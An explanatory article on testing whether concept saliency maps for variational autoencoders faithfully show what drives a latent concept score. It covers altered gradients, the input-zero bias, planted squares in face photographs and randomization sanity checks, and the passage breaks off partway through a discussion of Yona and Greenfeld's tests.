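# Testing whether concept saliency maps show what drives a latent concept

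## What a concept saliency map claims and what there is to check

A concept saliency map shows how much each part of one input to a neural network matters to a concept inside the network. The input is usually a photograph, the parts are its pixels, and the concept is something a person can name, such as "smiling" or "wearing a hat". Researchers use these maps to find out what a network has learned from its training data, even if it wasn't trained to recognise the concept.

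Ordinary saliency maps predate concept saliency maps and apply to classifiers. A classifier gives an image a numerical score for each category it can choose from. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented maps that show, for every pixel, how fast one category's score changes when that pixel changes slightly. This rate of change is the gradient of the score, and a computer gets it for all pixels in a single backward pass, a calculation that runs from the score back through the network to the input. A network that has learned from unlabelled data has no categories, so it has no such score to start from. Concept saliency maps are a way to supply one.

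### Encoders and latent codes

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called the latent code. In an autoencoder, a second part called the decoder reconstructs the input from the code, and training adjusts both parts to bring the reconstruction close to the original. The code is usually far shorter than the input, so it can hold only the information that helps most in reconstructing the input.

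The variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds randomness to this. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes an encoder that gives a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and a decoder that works from a random draw around those means. Training balances the reconstruction error against a penalty that grows as the distribution of codes for an input departs from a fixed bell curve. This penalty keeps the codes of different inputs in one shared region.

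This training uses no labels for smiles, yet smiles have a direction in the space of codes. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, trained a variant of the VAE on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no tags each. They didn't use the tags in training. Afterwards they took the average code of the faces with a given tag, subtracted the average code of the faces without it, and added the result to the code of another face. The decoder then produced that face with the tagged feature, such as eyeglasses or bangs. A direction taken to represent a concept is called a concept vector, and this way of computing it is called the difference of means.

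In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) also used such vectors to classify faces. He multiplied a face's code by the smile vector number by number, added up the results (the dot product), and used the total as a smile score. With a VAE, a cut-off on that score separated smiling from unsmiling faces with 87% accuracy.

### From a concept vector to a map

Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, put these pieces together. Their method has six steps:

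1. Train a VAE on the data, or take one that somebody has already trained.
2. Run the encoder on the inputs to get their latent codes.
3. Choose an attribute and split the codes into those of inputs that have it and those of inputs that lack it.
4. Subtract the second group's average from the first group's average. The result is the concept vector c.
5. For the input of interest, with code z, compute the concept score S = c · z.
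6. Differentiate S with respect to each pixel. The derivatives, laid out as an image, are the map.

In symbols, with x_i for the value of pixel i:

```
c    =  mean(codes with the attribute) − mean(codes without it)
S    =  c · z  =  c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 + ...
M_i  =  ∂S/∂x_i  =  c_1 ∂z_1/∂x_i + c_2 ∂z_2/∂x_i + ...
```

The formulas treat the code as a single list, and for a VAE the natural choice is the list of means. In the network that Brocki and Chung trained on faces, an image consists of 49,152 numbers (128 by 128 pixels in three colours) and its code has 400.

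For example, suppose images have three pixels and an encoder gives the code z = (x1 + x2, x3). If the images with the concept have the average code (1.5, 0.4) and those without it have (0.5, 0.4), the concept vector is the difference, (1, 0), and the concept score is 1 · (x1 + x2) + 0 · x3 = x1 + x2. Raising pixel 1 or pixel 2 by a small amount raises the score by the same amount. Raising pixel 3 changes the code but not the score, so the map is (1, 1, 0). Every image gets the same map because this encoder is linear, but in a real encoder the derivatives vary from one image to the next.

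The map concerns the encoder, and the decoder does not appear in the last formula. Adding the smile vector to a code and decoding a smiling face shows how the decoder responds to that direction. A convincing edited face is therefore some evidence that the vector is related to smiling, but it is not evidence about which pixels affect the score.

The examples of the attribute in step 3 can come from ready-made tags, a user's own selection, or a program that groups similar codes. Brocki and Chung also applied the method to gene activity in mouse brain tissue, where no tags exist. The vector can also be something other than a difference of means. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) works inside ordinary classifiers. It fits a straight boundary between a layer's responses to examples of the concept and its responses to random images, and uses the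 direction at right angles to that boundary, called a concept activation vector (CAV). Newer methods also use gradients. *CE-FAM* (2025) uses gradients of concept prediction scores to weight the network's internal feature maps, then adds up the weighted maps to show where the concept is.

### Two altered gradients

Plain gradient maps of deep networks tend to look like static. Brocki and Chung therefore show their results with two altered gradients, guided backpropagation and rectified gradient, which give cleaner pictures. Both change what happens at the network's rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. During the backward pass a signal R arrives at the unit from the later layers, and it measures how the score depends on the unit's output a. The three rules differ in when the signal continues towards the pixels:

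- The plain gradient passes R on if a is above zero.
- Guided backpropagation passes R on if a and R are both above zero.
- Rectified gradient passes R on if the product a · R is above a threshold τ.

With τ = 1, four units would behave like this:

| Output a | Arriving signal R | Plain gradient passes | Guided backpropagation passes | Rectified gradient passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
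| 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019), which introduced rectified gradient, sets τ at a percentile of the products in each layer rather than at a fixed number. Its main comparisons use the 98th percentile, so only the strongest few signals survive. At the end, the method multiplies each pixel's result by the pixel's value and sets anything negative to zero. When τ is zero, it gives the same map as guided backpropagation with the same final steps. Guided backpropagation can apply its altered rule at every ReLU or only at those in the convolutional layers, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried both.

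The values in the cleaner picture no longer have their original meaning. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced guided backpropagation, describes the result as an imputed version of the gradient, not the true one. Suppose a score is x1 − x2, and each pixel passes through its own ReLU before the subtraction. For positive pixel values, the true gradient is (1, −1). Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal and returns (1, 0), so pixel 2 drops out of the map although it affects the score as strongly as pixel 1. One therefore has to test whether an altered map still shows what affects the score.

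### Three claims in one picture

Suppose a map for "smiling" is bright around the mouth and dark elsewhere. Anyone who presents it as an explanation is making three claims at once:

- The concept vector stands for smiling, and not for something that tends to come along with smiling.
- The map marks the pixels that change the concept score.
- The marked region is where people see a smile.

The claim about the vector relates a direction to a word, the claim about the map relates a picture to a network, and the claim about the region relates that picture to human judgement. Any one of these claims can be true while another is false.

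The first thing to check is whether the vector captures only the concept. In the three-pixel images, suppose pixels 1 and 2 are the mouth, pixel 3 is the hair, and the smiling people in the data happen to have hair that is brighter by 0.5 on average. The difference of means becomes (1, 0.5), the score x1 + x2 + 0.5 · x3, and the map (1, 1, 0.5). The map describes this score exactly, but the score measures smiling mixed with hair colour.

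This problem occurs in real data. Larsen and colleagues warned that the difference of means would have trouble with attributes that often occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick, and White found the same problem with smiles. By his count, 17% of the photographs in CelebA show smiling men, 31% smiling women, 25% unsmiling men and 27% unsmiling women. Men are thus about 35% of the smiling group and 48% of the unsmiling group. If smiling and being male each shifted the code by a fixed amount, the difference of means would equal the smile shift minus 0.13 times the male shift. Subtracting that vector to remove a smile would then also push the face towards "male", as White saw in his edited pictures. He corrected the vector by duplicating photographs until the groups were balanced. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) similarly balances smiling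 against the other attributes it models before computing their vectors.

Balancing works only for attributes that somebody has tagged. White's vector for "blurry", applied in reverse, sharpened faces but also brightened them. He suspected that the people who tagged the photographs were more likely to call a dark one blurry, and CelebA has no brightness tag to correct for this.

Sometimes a map does not reveal that the concept vector is inaccurate. White found an open mouth in 75% of the smiling faces in CelebA and 23% of the others, so an uncorrected smile vector has a large "mouth open" component. A map for either concept would presumably highlight the mouth, and comparing it with an outline of the mouth could not distinguish the two. A vector can also be meaningless, since even a randomly chosen set of images yields one, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues point out. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan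 and colleagues, 2026), which builds maps from concept activation vectors, therefore uses one measure for how well a vector matches its concept and separate tests for the faithfulness of the maps.

A concept saliency map can be wrong even when the concept vector is right. In the earlier example with concept vector (1, 0) and image (0, 0.8, 0.5), pixel 1 is black and the gradient is (1, 1, 0). Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values, as rectified gradient does in its last step, gives (0, 0.8, 0). The map then assigns pixel 1 zero importance, although the score responds to it exactly as it does to pixel 2. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (Brocki and Chung, 2020) showed the same problem in a classifier trained to detect black squares in photographs. The classifier was 99.8% accurate, but rectified gradient gave the squares zero importance.

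The plain gradient can also miss pixels that matter, because it measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the score is x1 + x2, capped at 1, and both pixels equal 1. The sum is 2, so a slight change to either pixel leaves the score at 1, and the map is (0, 0, 0). Blacking out both pixels, however, would lower the score to 0. Researchers call this saturation, and Kim, Seo and colleagues list it among the explanations others had offered for poor gradient maps.

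The remaining check is whether the map highlights the region where a person would locate the concept, but a correct map can fail it. Suppose the vector (1, 0) and the map (1, 1, 0) are both correct, pixel 1 is the mouth, and pixel 2 is the cheek, which rises when a person smiles. If a researcher asks someone to outline the smile, they may outline only the mouth, and half of what the map highlights then lies outside the outline. The region can also match when nothing else does. The faces in CelebA are aligned, so a fixed bright spot in the lower middle of the picture would land on the mouth in many photographs, and someone could paint it there without using a network.

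### Faithfulness and localisation

Two of these claims have names in the literature. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map marks the features that change the score. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, state that a map should ideally identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. Localisation is the degree to which a map overlaps the region that people have annotated. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) draws the same distinction and measures the two separately. The terms are not settled, though, and *SL-CBM* (2026) uses "locality faithfulness" for the requirement that a concept's map highlight the information most relevant to that concept. These definitions come mostly from work on classifiers. For a concept saliency map, the concept score replaces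 the class score.

Measuring faithfulness requires changing the input and seeing how the concept score changes. For the three-pixel image (1, 1, 1) with the concept vector (1, 0), blacking out pixels 1, 2 and 3 one at a time lowers the score by 1, 1 and 0, which agrees with the map (1, 1, 0). Localisation can be measured without the network, using only the map and an outline drawn by people. One common measure is the share of the map's total brightness inside the outline, which here is 100% if people outlined pixels 1 and 2, and 50% if they outlined only pixel 1. Another is the pointing game, which is based on whether the map's brightest pixel lies inside the outline.

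A saliency map's measured faithfulness depends on how the test removes parts of the input. Poolpol and colleagues hid parts of breast scans from a classifier, most important parts first, and tracked its confidence; a lower average means a better map. When they painted the parts black, Grad-CAM, a well-known method, scored 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for a random order. When they instead removed the parts from the network's internal computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512.

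The test also concerns faithfulness to the network rather than to the task. Poolpol and colleagues make this distinction, which clears up an older result. Kim, Seo and colleagues trained a classifier on images whose upper left corners they had replaced with random noise. Gradient maps highlighted the noise even though it carried no information about the right answer, so the researchers concluded that the maps could be untruthful. But a nonzero gradient means that the score did respond, at least slightly, to those pixels. The maps correctly showed how this network responded to tiny changes, although they were misleading about what is useful for the task. The 2020 paper by Brocki and Chung also notes that a noisy map may accurately reflect the model.

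Annotations can only be a proxy for what a network relies on. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on maps for classifiers, explains that people can record where a tumour or a dog is, but the evidence a model uses is internal to it and need not coincide with that place. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A map that marks the water is faithful but poorly localised, and a test against outlines of boats would score it below an unfaithful map that marks the boat.

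The same paper has a possible example of this in brain scans. It measures lift, the share of the map inside the tumour's outline divided by the share of the image the tumour occupies, so a uniform map scores 1. The proposed method reached a median lift of 4.20 for meningiomas, which have sharp edges, but only 1.73 for gliomas, which spread into the surrounding tissue, although the two kinds of tumour cover similar areas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use swelling and displaced tissue outside the glioma's outline. If so, the maps could be faithful and still score badly. We can't tell from lift alone whether this explanation is right or the simpler one is, that the glioma maps are worse.

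Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured localisation and faithfulness on the same models. They trained a classifier for three types of brain tumour on 3,064 scan slices, once in the usual way and once with an extra training term that encourages the map to move along with the image when the image is cropped or flipped. The extra term improved localisation. The map's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%, and the share of the map inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. The score improved from 0.73 to 0.78 on a test that restores pixels in order of importance, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 on one that deletes them, and stayed at 0.57 on one that removes whole regions. The changes in the first two tests are no larger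 than the variation between different splits of the patients. The study therefore shows that localisation can clearly improve without a clear improvement in faithfulness, but not that faithfulness fell.

### What can serve as an answer key

Checking any of the three claims requires knowing something about the right answer independently of the map. Several methods can provide this knowledge, but they do not all test the same claim.

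The most direct way to check a map is to plant a feature in a random half of the images, as Brocki and Chung did with coloured squares in photographs of faces. The experimenter then knows exactly which pixels the feature covers. Because chance decides which images get it, the feature should not correlate with hair colour or any other attribute, which also helps keep those attributes out of the concept vector. The experimenter still has to confirm that the concept score separates images with the feature from those without it, because a dark map may otherwise mean that the encoder ignored the feature. Some planted features, such as blur, cover the whole image. White made a cleaner blur vector by blurring photographs himself and subtracting the average codes, and it sharpened faces without brightening them. That is good evidence about the vector, but it gives no region to compare a map with.

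Controlled training, which comes closest to testing faithfulness, arranges the training data so that the experimenter knows which cues could help a network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues built such a dataset for classifiers. They call the resulting ground truth approximate, which is reasonable because training data limit what a network can learn without determining what it does learn. The noisy corner used by Kim, Seo and colleagues applies the same idea to a region known to be useless.

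If the right direction in the space of codes is known, one can compare the estimated vector with it. In the three-pixel example, the encoder's first number is x1 + x2 by construction, so the direction for that sum is (1, 0). An estimate of (0.9, 0.3) from a limited sample would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that direction, where 1 means the same direction. The resulting map would be (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) instead of (1, 1, 0). This comparison tests the vector and shows how an error in it affects the map, but it does not establish where people see the concept.

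Human annotations are the most plentiful reference for checking maps of natural photographs. A tag for the whole image, like those in CelebA, is enough to compute a concept vector and test whether the score separates images with the tag from those without it. Testing localisation requires an outline or a marked point. Both kinds of annotation reflect the habits of the people who made them, and for some attributes, such as "attractive" or "oval face", Brocki and Chung doubt that people agree or that there is any common visual feature.

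Finally, a program can draw the images from a list of settings such as shape, size and position. The experimenter then knows these generating factors exactly, and can change one while holding the rest fixed to see how the code changes. But several factors may act on the same pixels. Enlarging a square and rotating it both change the pixels along its edge, so correct maps for size and orientation can look much alike.

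## Coloured squares planted in photographs of faces

Brocki and Chung tested concept saliency maps on CelebA, first with attributes that the dataset already tags, such as smiling, and then with coloured squares that they had drawn into the photographs. With the tagged attributes, the maps tended to miss dark things, and the squares helped to trace the cause.

The network was a VAE trained for 50 passes through CelebA's 202,593 photographs. Its encoder has five layers of small filters, each halving the width and height of the image, and two more layers that reduce the result to the latent code. For each attribute, Brocki and Chung averaged the codes of 2,000 images to get a concept vector. They then picked photographs with the highest concept scores and made two maps of each, one with guided backpropagation and one with rectified gradient.

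### Smiles, eyebrows, hats and glasses

The maps often matched intuition, and eyebrows and hats stood out clearly. For smiling, guided backpropagation emphasised the mouth and chin, while rectified gradient emphasised the teeth and cheeks and produced a cleaner map. For eyeglasses, the maps highlighted the correct part of the face but not the glasses themselves. The map for the hat example also mistakenly highlighted the person's teeth and parts of a racket.

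Brocki and Chung judged all of this by eye. They didn't compare the maps with outlines or cover any pixels to see whether the score changed. They also made the test easier by choosing the photographs with the highest scores, which meant the hat map and the smile map came from different pictures. A hat is a large object with strong edges, so a map might mark it regardless of the concept. Making both maps for one photograph of a smiling person in a hat would have been a better check.

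The two smile maps also differ, although they are for the same kind of score in the same network. The hat example gives some reason to distrust the one that emphasises teeth. If a map for hats highlights teeth, a map for smiles may highlight them partly because they are white (unless hats and smiles tend to occur together in CelebA, in which case the hat vector may partly encode smiling).

### Blue squares and black squares

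The saliency maps may have missed the glasses because the eyeglasses vector was poor, so the concept score hardly responded to glasses. Alternatively, the score may have responded, but the gradient calculation failed to trace that response back to the pixels showing the glasses.

To find out which, Brocki and Chung inserted blue squares into 10,000 photographs and retrained the VAE on data that included them. They also inserted black squares, though they mention retraining only for the blue ones. For each colour, they computed a concept vector for "has a square" and plotted separate histograms of the concept scores for 10,000 images with a square and 10,000 without.

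The histograms were well separated for both colours, with higher scores for the images that had a square. The face almost vanished from both maps. The map for the blue square highlighted the square, but the map for the black square highlighted only parts of the square's edges.

This means the concept vector is not mainly at fault. The score depends only on the image's code and the vector, and both exist before anyone computes a gradient. If the encoder had failed to encode black squares, or if the vector had pointed in an irrelevant direction, the two histograms would have overlapped. They didn't, so the score contained information about the black square, and the gradient step must have lost it.

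It is still unclear what went wrong in the gradient step. The histograms show the effect of adding a whole square, whereas a gradient shows the effect of slightly changing a square that is already there. If the score had saturated, even an exact gradient could be close to zero inside the square. A plain gradient map of the black square would have helped distinguish saturation from a fault in the altered gradients, but Brocki and Chung show only maps made with altered gradients.

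### How dark evidence disappears

Computers usually store a pixel's brightness as a number from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose a concept score depends on the brightness x of one greyscale pixel through S = 2 · (1 − x), so that a darker pixel gives a higher score. If the pixel is black, the score is 2. Painting over it with a skin tone of brightness 0.7 lowers the score to 0.6, so the pixel matters. The gradient of the score with respect to x is −2, and the minus sign means that brightening the pixel lowers the score.

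Brocki and Chung mention that one can clip negative gradients to find the pixels that do most to raise the score. Here, clipping would turn this pixel's −2 into 0 and remove it from the map. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a ball, which has a positive gradient if it is white on a dark background and a negative one if it is dark on a bright background. They found that the absolute value of the gradient gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. Positive gradients are enough for handwritten digits that are always white on black.

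The other way is to multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, as rectified gradient does in its last step. The table shows both ways for four invented pixels. The last column shows the product of gradient and pixel value, with negative results set to zero.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Absolute gradient | Clipped gradient | Value × gradient, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White tooth; brightness raises the score | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
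| Dark glasses frame; darkness raises the score | 0.1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Black square; darkness raises the score | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Black pixel; brightness would raise the score | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The score is equally sensitive to all four pixels, but the last column shows only the tooth. Even among pixels with positive gradients, multiplication gives more weight to the bright ones, which would explain the teeth in the hat map.

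It would also explain why the blue square remained visible. A pure blue pixel has the values (0, 0, 1) for red, green and blue. With a gradient of (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5), multiplication gives (0, 0, 0.5), so the pixel still shows up through its blue channel. A black pixel, (0, 0, 0), gives zero for any gradient. The partly lit edges of the black square fit this too. The encoder's first filters are five pixels wide, so a filter at the border covers both the square and the skin next to it, and the skin pixels are not zero.

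There is a reason for multiplying. In a linear model each input adds its value times its weight to the score, so the product is what that input contributed. Kim and colleagues, who introduced rectified gradient, use this example to justify their rule:

```
f             =  a1 + 10·a2 − 100·a3 + 1000·a4 + b
values        =  (3, 2, 1, 0)
gradient      =  (1, 10, −100, 1000)
contributions =  (3, 20, −100, 0)
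```

Their rule selects a2, which contributes the most. It passes over a3 because a3 lowers the output, and over a4 because a4 is zero, although the output is most sensitive to a4. Passing over a4 makes sense if zero means that nothing is there, but a black square in a photograph also consists of zeros. The products measure each pixel's contribution relative to a black image, so they are zero for a black square. Smilkov and colleagues had warned in 2017 that multiplying hides a black ball on a white background even if the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

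Rectified gradient also has a threshold at every ReLU. Whether this blocks black pixels too depends on how the network represents darkness. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(1 − x) is active when the pixel is dark and outputs 1 when it is black. If the threshold is 1 and a signal of 2 arrives, the product of the output and the signal is 2, so the signal passes and the pixel receives a gradient of −2. In this case, the evidence is lost only at the final multiplication.

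A unit that computes ReLU(x) is active when the pixel is bright. If its activity lowers the score, both altered rules block the negative signal, and a dark glasses frame drops out of the map as pixel 2 did in the earlier score x1 − x2. When the pixel is completely black, the unit is off and even the plain gradient passes nothing. So the rules inside the network can also delete dark evidence if the network represents darkness as low activity in units that respond to light.

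The formulas in the 2019 paper do not separate these effects. Brocki and Chung write the threshold rule with the pixels as the lowest layer, so the rule multiplies each pixel's value by its signal, and a pixel with value zero never exceeds the threshold. The original definition by Kim and colleagues applies the threshold to units inside the network and uses the pixel values only at the end.

### The follow-up on input bias

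In their 2020 follow-up, Brocki and Chung blamed the final multiplication by pixel values. They tested this in three settings:

- They drew black squares on 4,000 photographs from Imagenette, a small collection of everyday images, for the classifier described earlier.
- They returned to eyeglasses in the CelebA VAE, the case that had first shown the problem.
- They made maps of grey owls with ResNet50, a standard image classifier that takes rescaled pixel values, so that zero is a middling grey instead of black. The blind spot moved to grey.

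The owls are the most informative of the three because they show that the problem is the value zero, not darkness. In the example above, rescaling the pixel to run from −1 to 1 turns the score into 1 − x, with a gradient of −1. The black pixel now has the value −1, so its product is +1 and it appears in the map. A mid-grey pixel has the value 0 and disappears. The photograph and the score are the same as before, and only the numbers representing the colours have changed. Kim and colleagues had scaled the small images in some of their tests to run from −1 to 1, so those tests could not have shown a blind spot at black.

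Brocki and Chung report that leaving out the final multiplication while keeping the threshold at each layer removes the bias. This suggests that the multiplication, rather than the threshold, causes the bias. The map also has to show negative gradients in some form, such as their absolute values, or clipping will hide the black square again.

They did not repeat the planted squares in the VAE, so the claim that multiplication caused that failure is an inference. The inference seems safe for rectified gradient, since multiplying by zero gives zero in any network. It is less certain for guided backpropagation, which in its original form has no multiplication. If dark glasses also vanish from a map made without multiplication, clipping or the blocking of negative signals is the more likely reason.

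Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *Feature salience*. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs and put a pale, translucent watermark on some of the photographs. Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance. The researchers then reversed the colour coding, so that 1 stood for the darkest colour, and retrained the classifiers, which were as accurate as before. With epsilon layer-wise relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the area's importance instead of raising it. Kim and colleagues note that for ReLU networks this method is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, so the reversal would be expected if the multiplication drives the result. Deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation, marked the watermark under both codings.

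### What the remedy leaves in place

The threshold that the remedy keeps may cause a different problem. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, made two maps of each photograph, one for the category a classifier scored highest and one for the category it scored lowest. The two maps should differ a good deal. Their correlation was 0.99 with both rectified gradient and guided backpropagation, and 0.44 with plain gradients. When the researchers changed rectified gradient's rule to let large negative products through as well, the correlation fell to 0.72.

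However, Kim and colleagues had considered letting large negative products through and rejected the idea because it would pass signals through units that lower the score. When they tried this in every layer but the last, the maps often missed the object or marked the background. They also argued that rectified gradient is sensitive to the category, because its maps changed when they altered images imperceptibly to change the classifier's answer. They judged both comparisons by eye. Khakzar and colleagues measured the similarity directly, so their evidence on whether the maps depend on the output is stronger. They also found that maps made with the changed rule pointed to the right object more often, in 59.5% of trials against 51.2%.

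The figure of 0.99 comes from tests on a classifier, so it may not carry over to concept scores in a VAE. If it does, the maps for "smiling" and "wearing a hat" would look much the same for a given photograph, and removing the multiplication would only make dark objects visible in both. Guided backpropagation has a related weakness in that its maps hardly change when the network's weights are randomized.

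### Limits of planted squares

A coloured square is about the easiest planted feature for a saliency map to mark, because it has sharp edges, one uniform colour and a small, known area. A map's failure to mark it is therefore more informative than a success, and we learn more about the method from the black square than from the blue one.

The main doubt about the blue square is that it might light up simply because it stands out. Clark and colleagues examined this with watermarks, which they put on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one set of training photographs, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. The network trained on the first set relied on the watermark: its chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. For the network trained on the second set, the chance stayed at about 0.89 in either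 case. Yet the maps of the two networks were hard to tell apart. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance of the watermarked area, while its presence in the test image explained between 45% and 67%. A simple edge detector, which uses no information from any network, also marked the watermark.

These results come from five methods at their default settings and one kind of classifier, and they don't include either of Brocki and Chung's altered gradients. The face nearly vanished from the map of the blue square, which counts against the simplest version of the worry, since an edge detector would have kept the eyes and the mouth. But the test lacks a control, such as a map for "smiling" made from the same photograph, blue square included. If the square is bright in that map too, we can learn little about the concept vector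 from its brightness in the first one. Clark and colleagues recommend planting features that blend into their surroundings. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) partly does this for classifiers by placing small circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books.

A method that finds one kind of planted feature may miss another. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) planted five kinds of change in photographs of birds: a watermark, blur, noise, and shifts in brightness and hue. They assigned two labels at random and changed only the images with one of them, so a classifier could do well only by using the change. Of 100 classifiers, 70 were more than 95% accurate, and maps for these should have assigned nearly all of the importance to the changed area. None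 of the five methods tested did so consistently. The best, SHAP, assigned an average of 69% of the importance to the changed area when it covered 40% of the image, and its success depended strongly on the kind of change. Making a change more visible did not reliably help the other methods.

Zhou and colleagues also found that maps often marked the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though a classifier can use either. Concept scores have the same problem, since an image can get a low score because it lacks a square, and it is not obvious which pixels a map should mark to show that. Brocki and Chung's example maps come from images with high scores, so they don't test whether a map can show that a square is missing.

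A smile is a much harder case than any of these. It has no clear boundary, changes the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth, and looks different on every face. It also combines bright teeth with shaded creases and dark corners of the mouth. A method that marks blue squares perfectly could still highlight the teeth and miss the creases, and many people would find the resulting map convincing.

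## Randomizing the network, the labels and the concept vector

Randomization tests don't require knowing where a concept appears in an image, so they can be used for a smile as well as for a planted square, whose position is known. The researcher replaces something that should determine the map, such as the network's weights, with a random version and makes the map again. If the new map matches the original, the original held little information about whatever was randomized.

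*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomization tests for classifiers. Guided backpropagation, which Brocki and Chung used on faces, did badly in both.

### Two tests for classifiers

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues took a trained network and replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, then those one block further down, and so on until the whole network was random. After each step, they made a map of the same image and compared it with the original map. Inception v3, a standard photograph classifier, took 17 steps. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others as trained, and got similar results.

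For example, the linear score w1 · x1 + w2 · x2 has gradient (w1, w2), so changing the weights changes the map. A method that returned the same map for any weights could not help anyone find a mistake in them.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it was more than 95% accurate on those images. It could only do this by memorising the shuffled labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

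They compared maps in three main ways:

- Rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by importance and measures how well the two orders agree. One version keeps the plus and minus signs, and the other uses absolute values.
- Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares small patches of the two maps by their averages, their variances and how they vary together.
- A third measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

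Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. In the weight test, the maps from these last two methods did not change, no matter how much of the network was random. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps did change, but for handwritten digits they still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so someone who saw only those maps could easily have accepted them.

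Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how similarity is measured. Measured by structural similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

### Signs that the eye misses

Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. The other, integrated gradients, first averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies in the same way. With many blocks randomized, both maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

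A small invented example shows how this can happen. Four pixels have the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and every gradient is either 1 or −1:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value × gradient, trained network | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −1 |
| Value × gradient, random network | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values, which are identical, and −0.2 for the signed values. A map of the absolute values would be the same for both networks because all of its visible structure comes from the pixel values.

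In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by computing integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. Without it, the maps of an Inception network looked random after a few layers were randomized, and their structural similarity to the original maps was little more than half what it was with the multiplication. They recommend that users compare maps made both ways. This advice also applies to rectified gradient, where leaving out the final multiplication should make a randomization test more informative, as well as making black objects visible.

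### Maps that resemble edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which only marks sharp changes in brightness. People may take the highlighted edges for an explanation because a classifier could plausibly use an object's edges.

They traced part of the resemblance to the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter everywhere in the image. Take a row of six pixels with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. An untrained filter multiplies each pixel by −2, adds the pixel to its right, and passes the result through a ReLU. The score is the sum of the outputs:

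```
uniform dark area     −2(0.2) + 0.2  =  −0.2   →  0
across the edge       −2(0.2) + 0.8  =   0.4   →  0.4
uniform bright area   −2(0.8) + 0.8  =  −0.8   →  0

gradient  =  (0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0)
```

Only the unit across the edge is active, so only the two pixels beside the edge have a gradient, even though nobody chose the weights to find edges. In general, the gradient at a pixel in such a network depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a single layer and suggested that something similar may hold for deeper networks.

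### Images with only one object

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of images could explain the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network should mark it, and a map for a random network may well mark it too. The two maps then agree even if the method works. Many photographs in ImageNet, the dataset used in most of these tests, also show one centred object.

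They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should use only part of what is in the picture:

- They deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from incomplete ones. On whole digits, its guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network.
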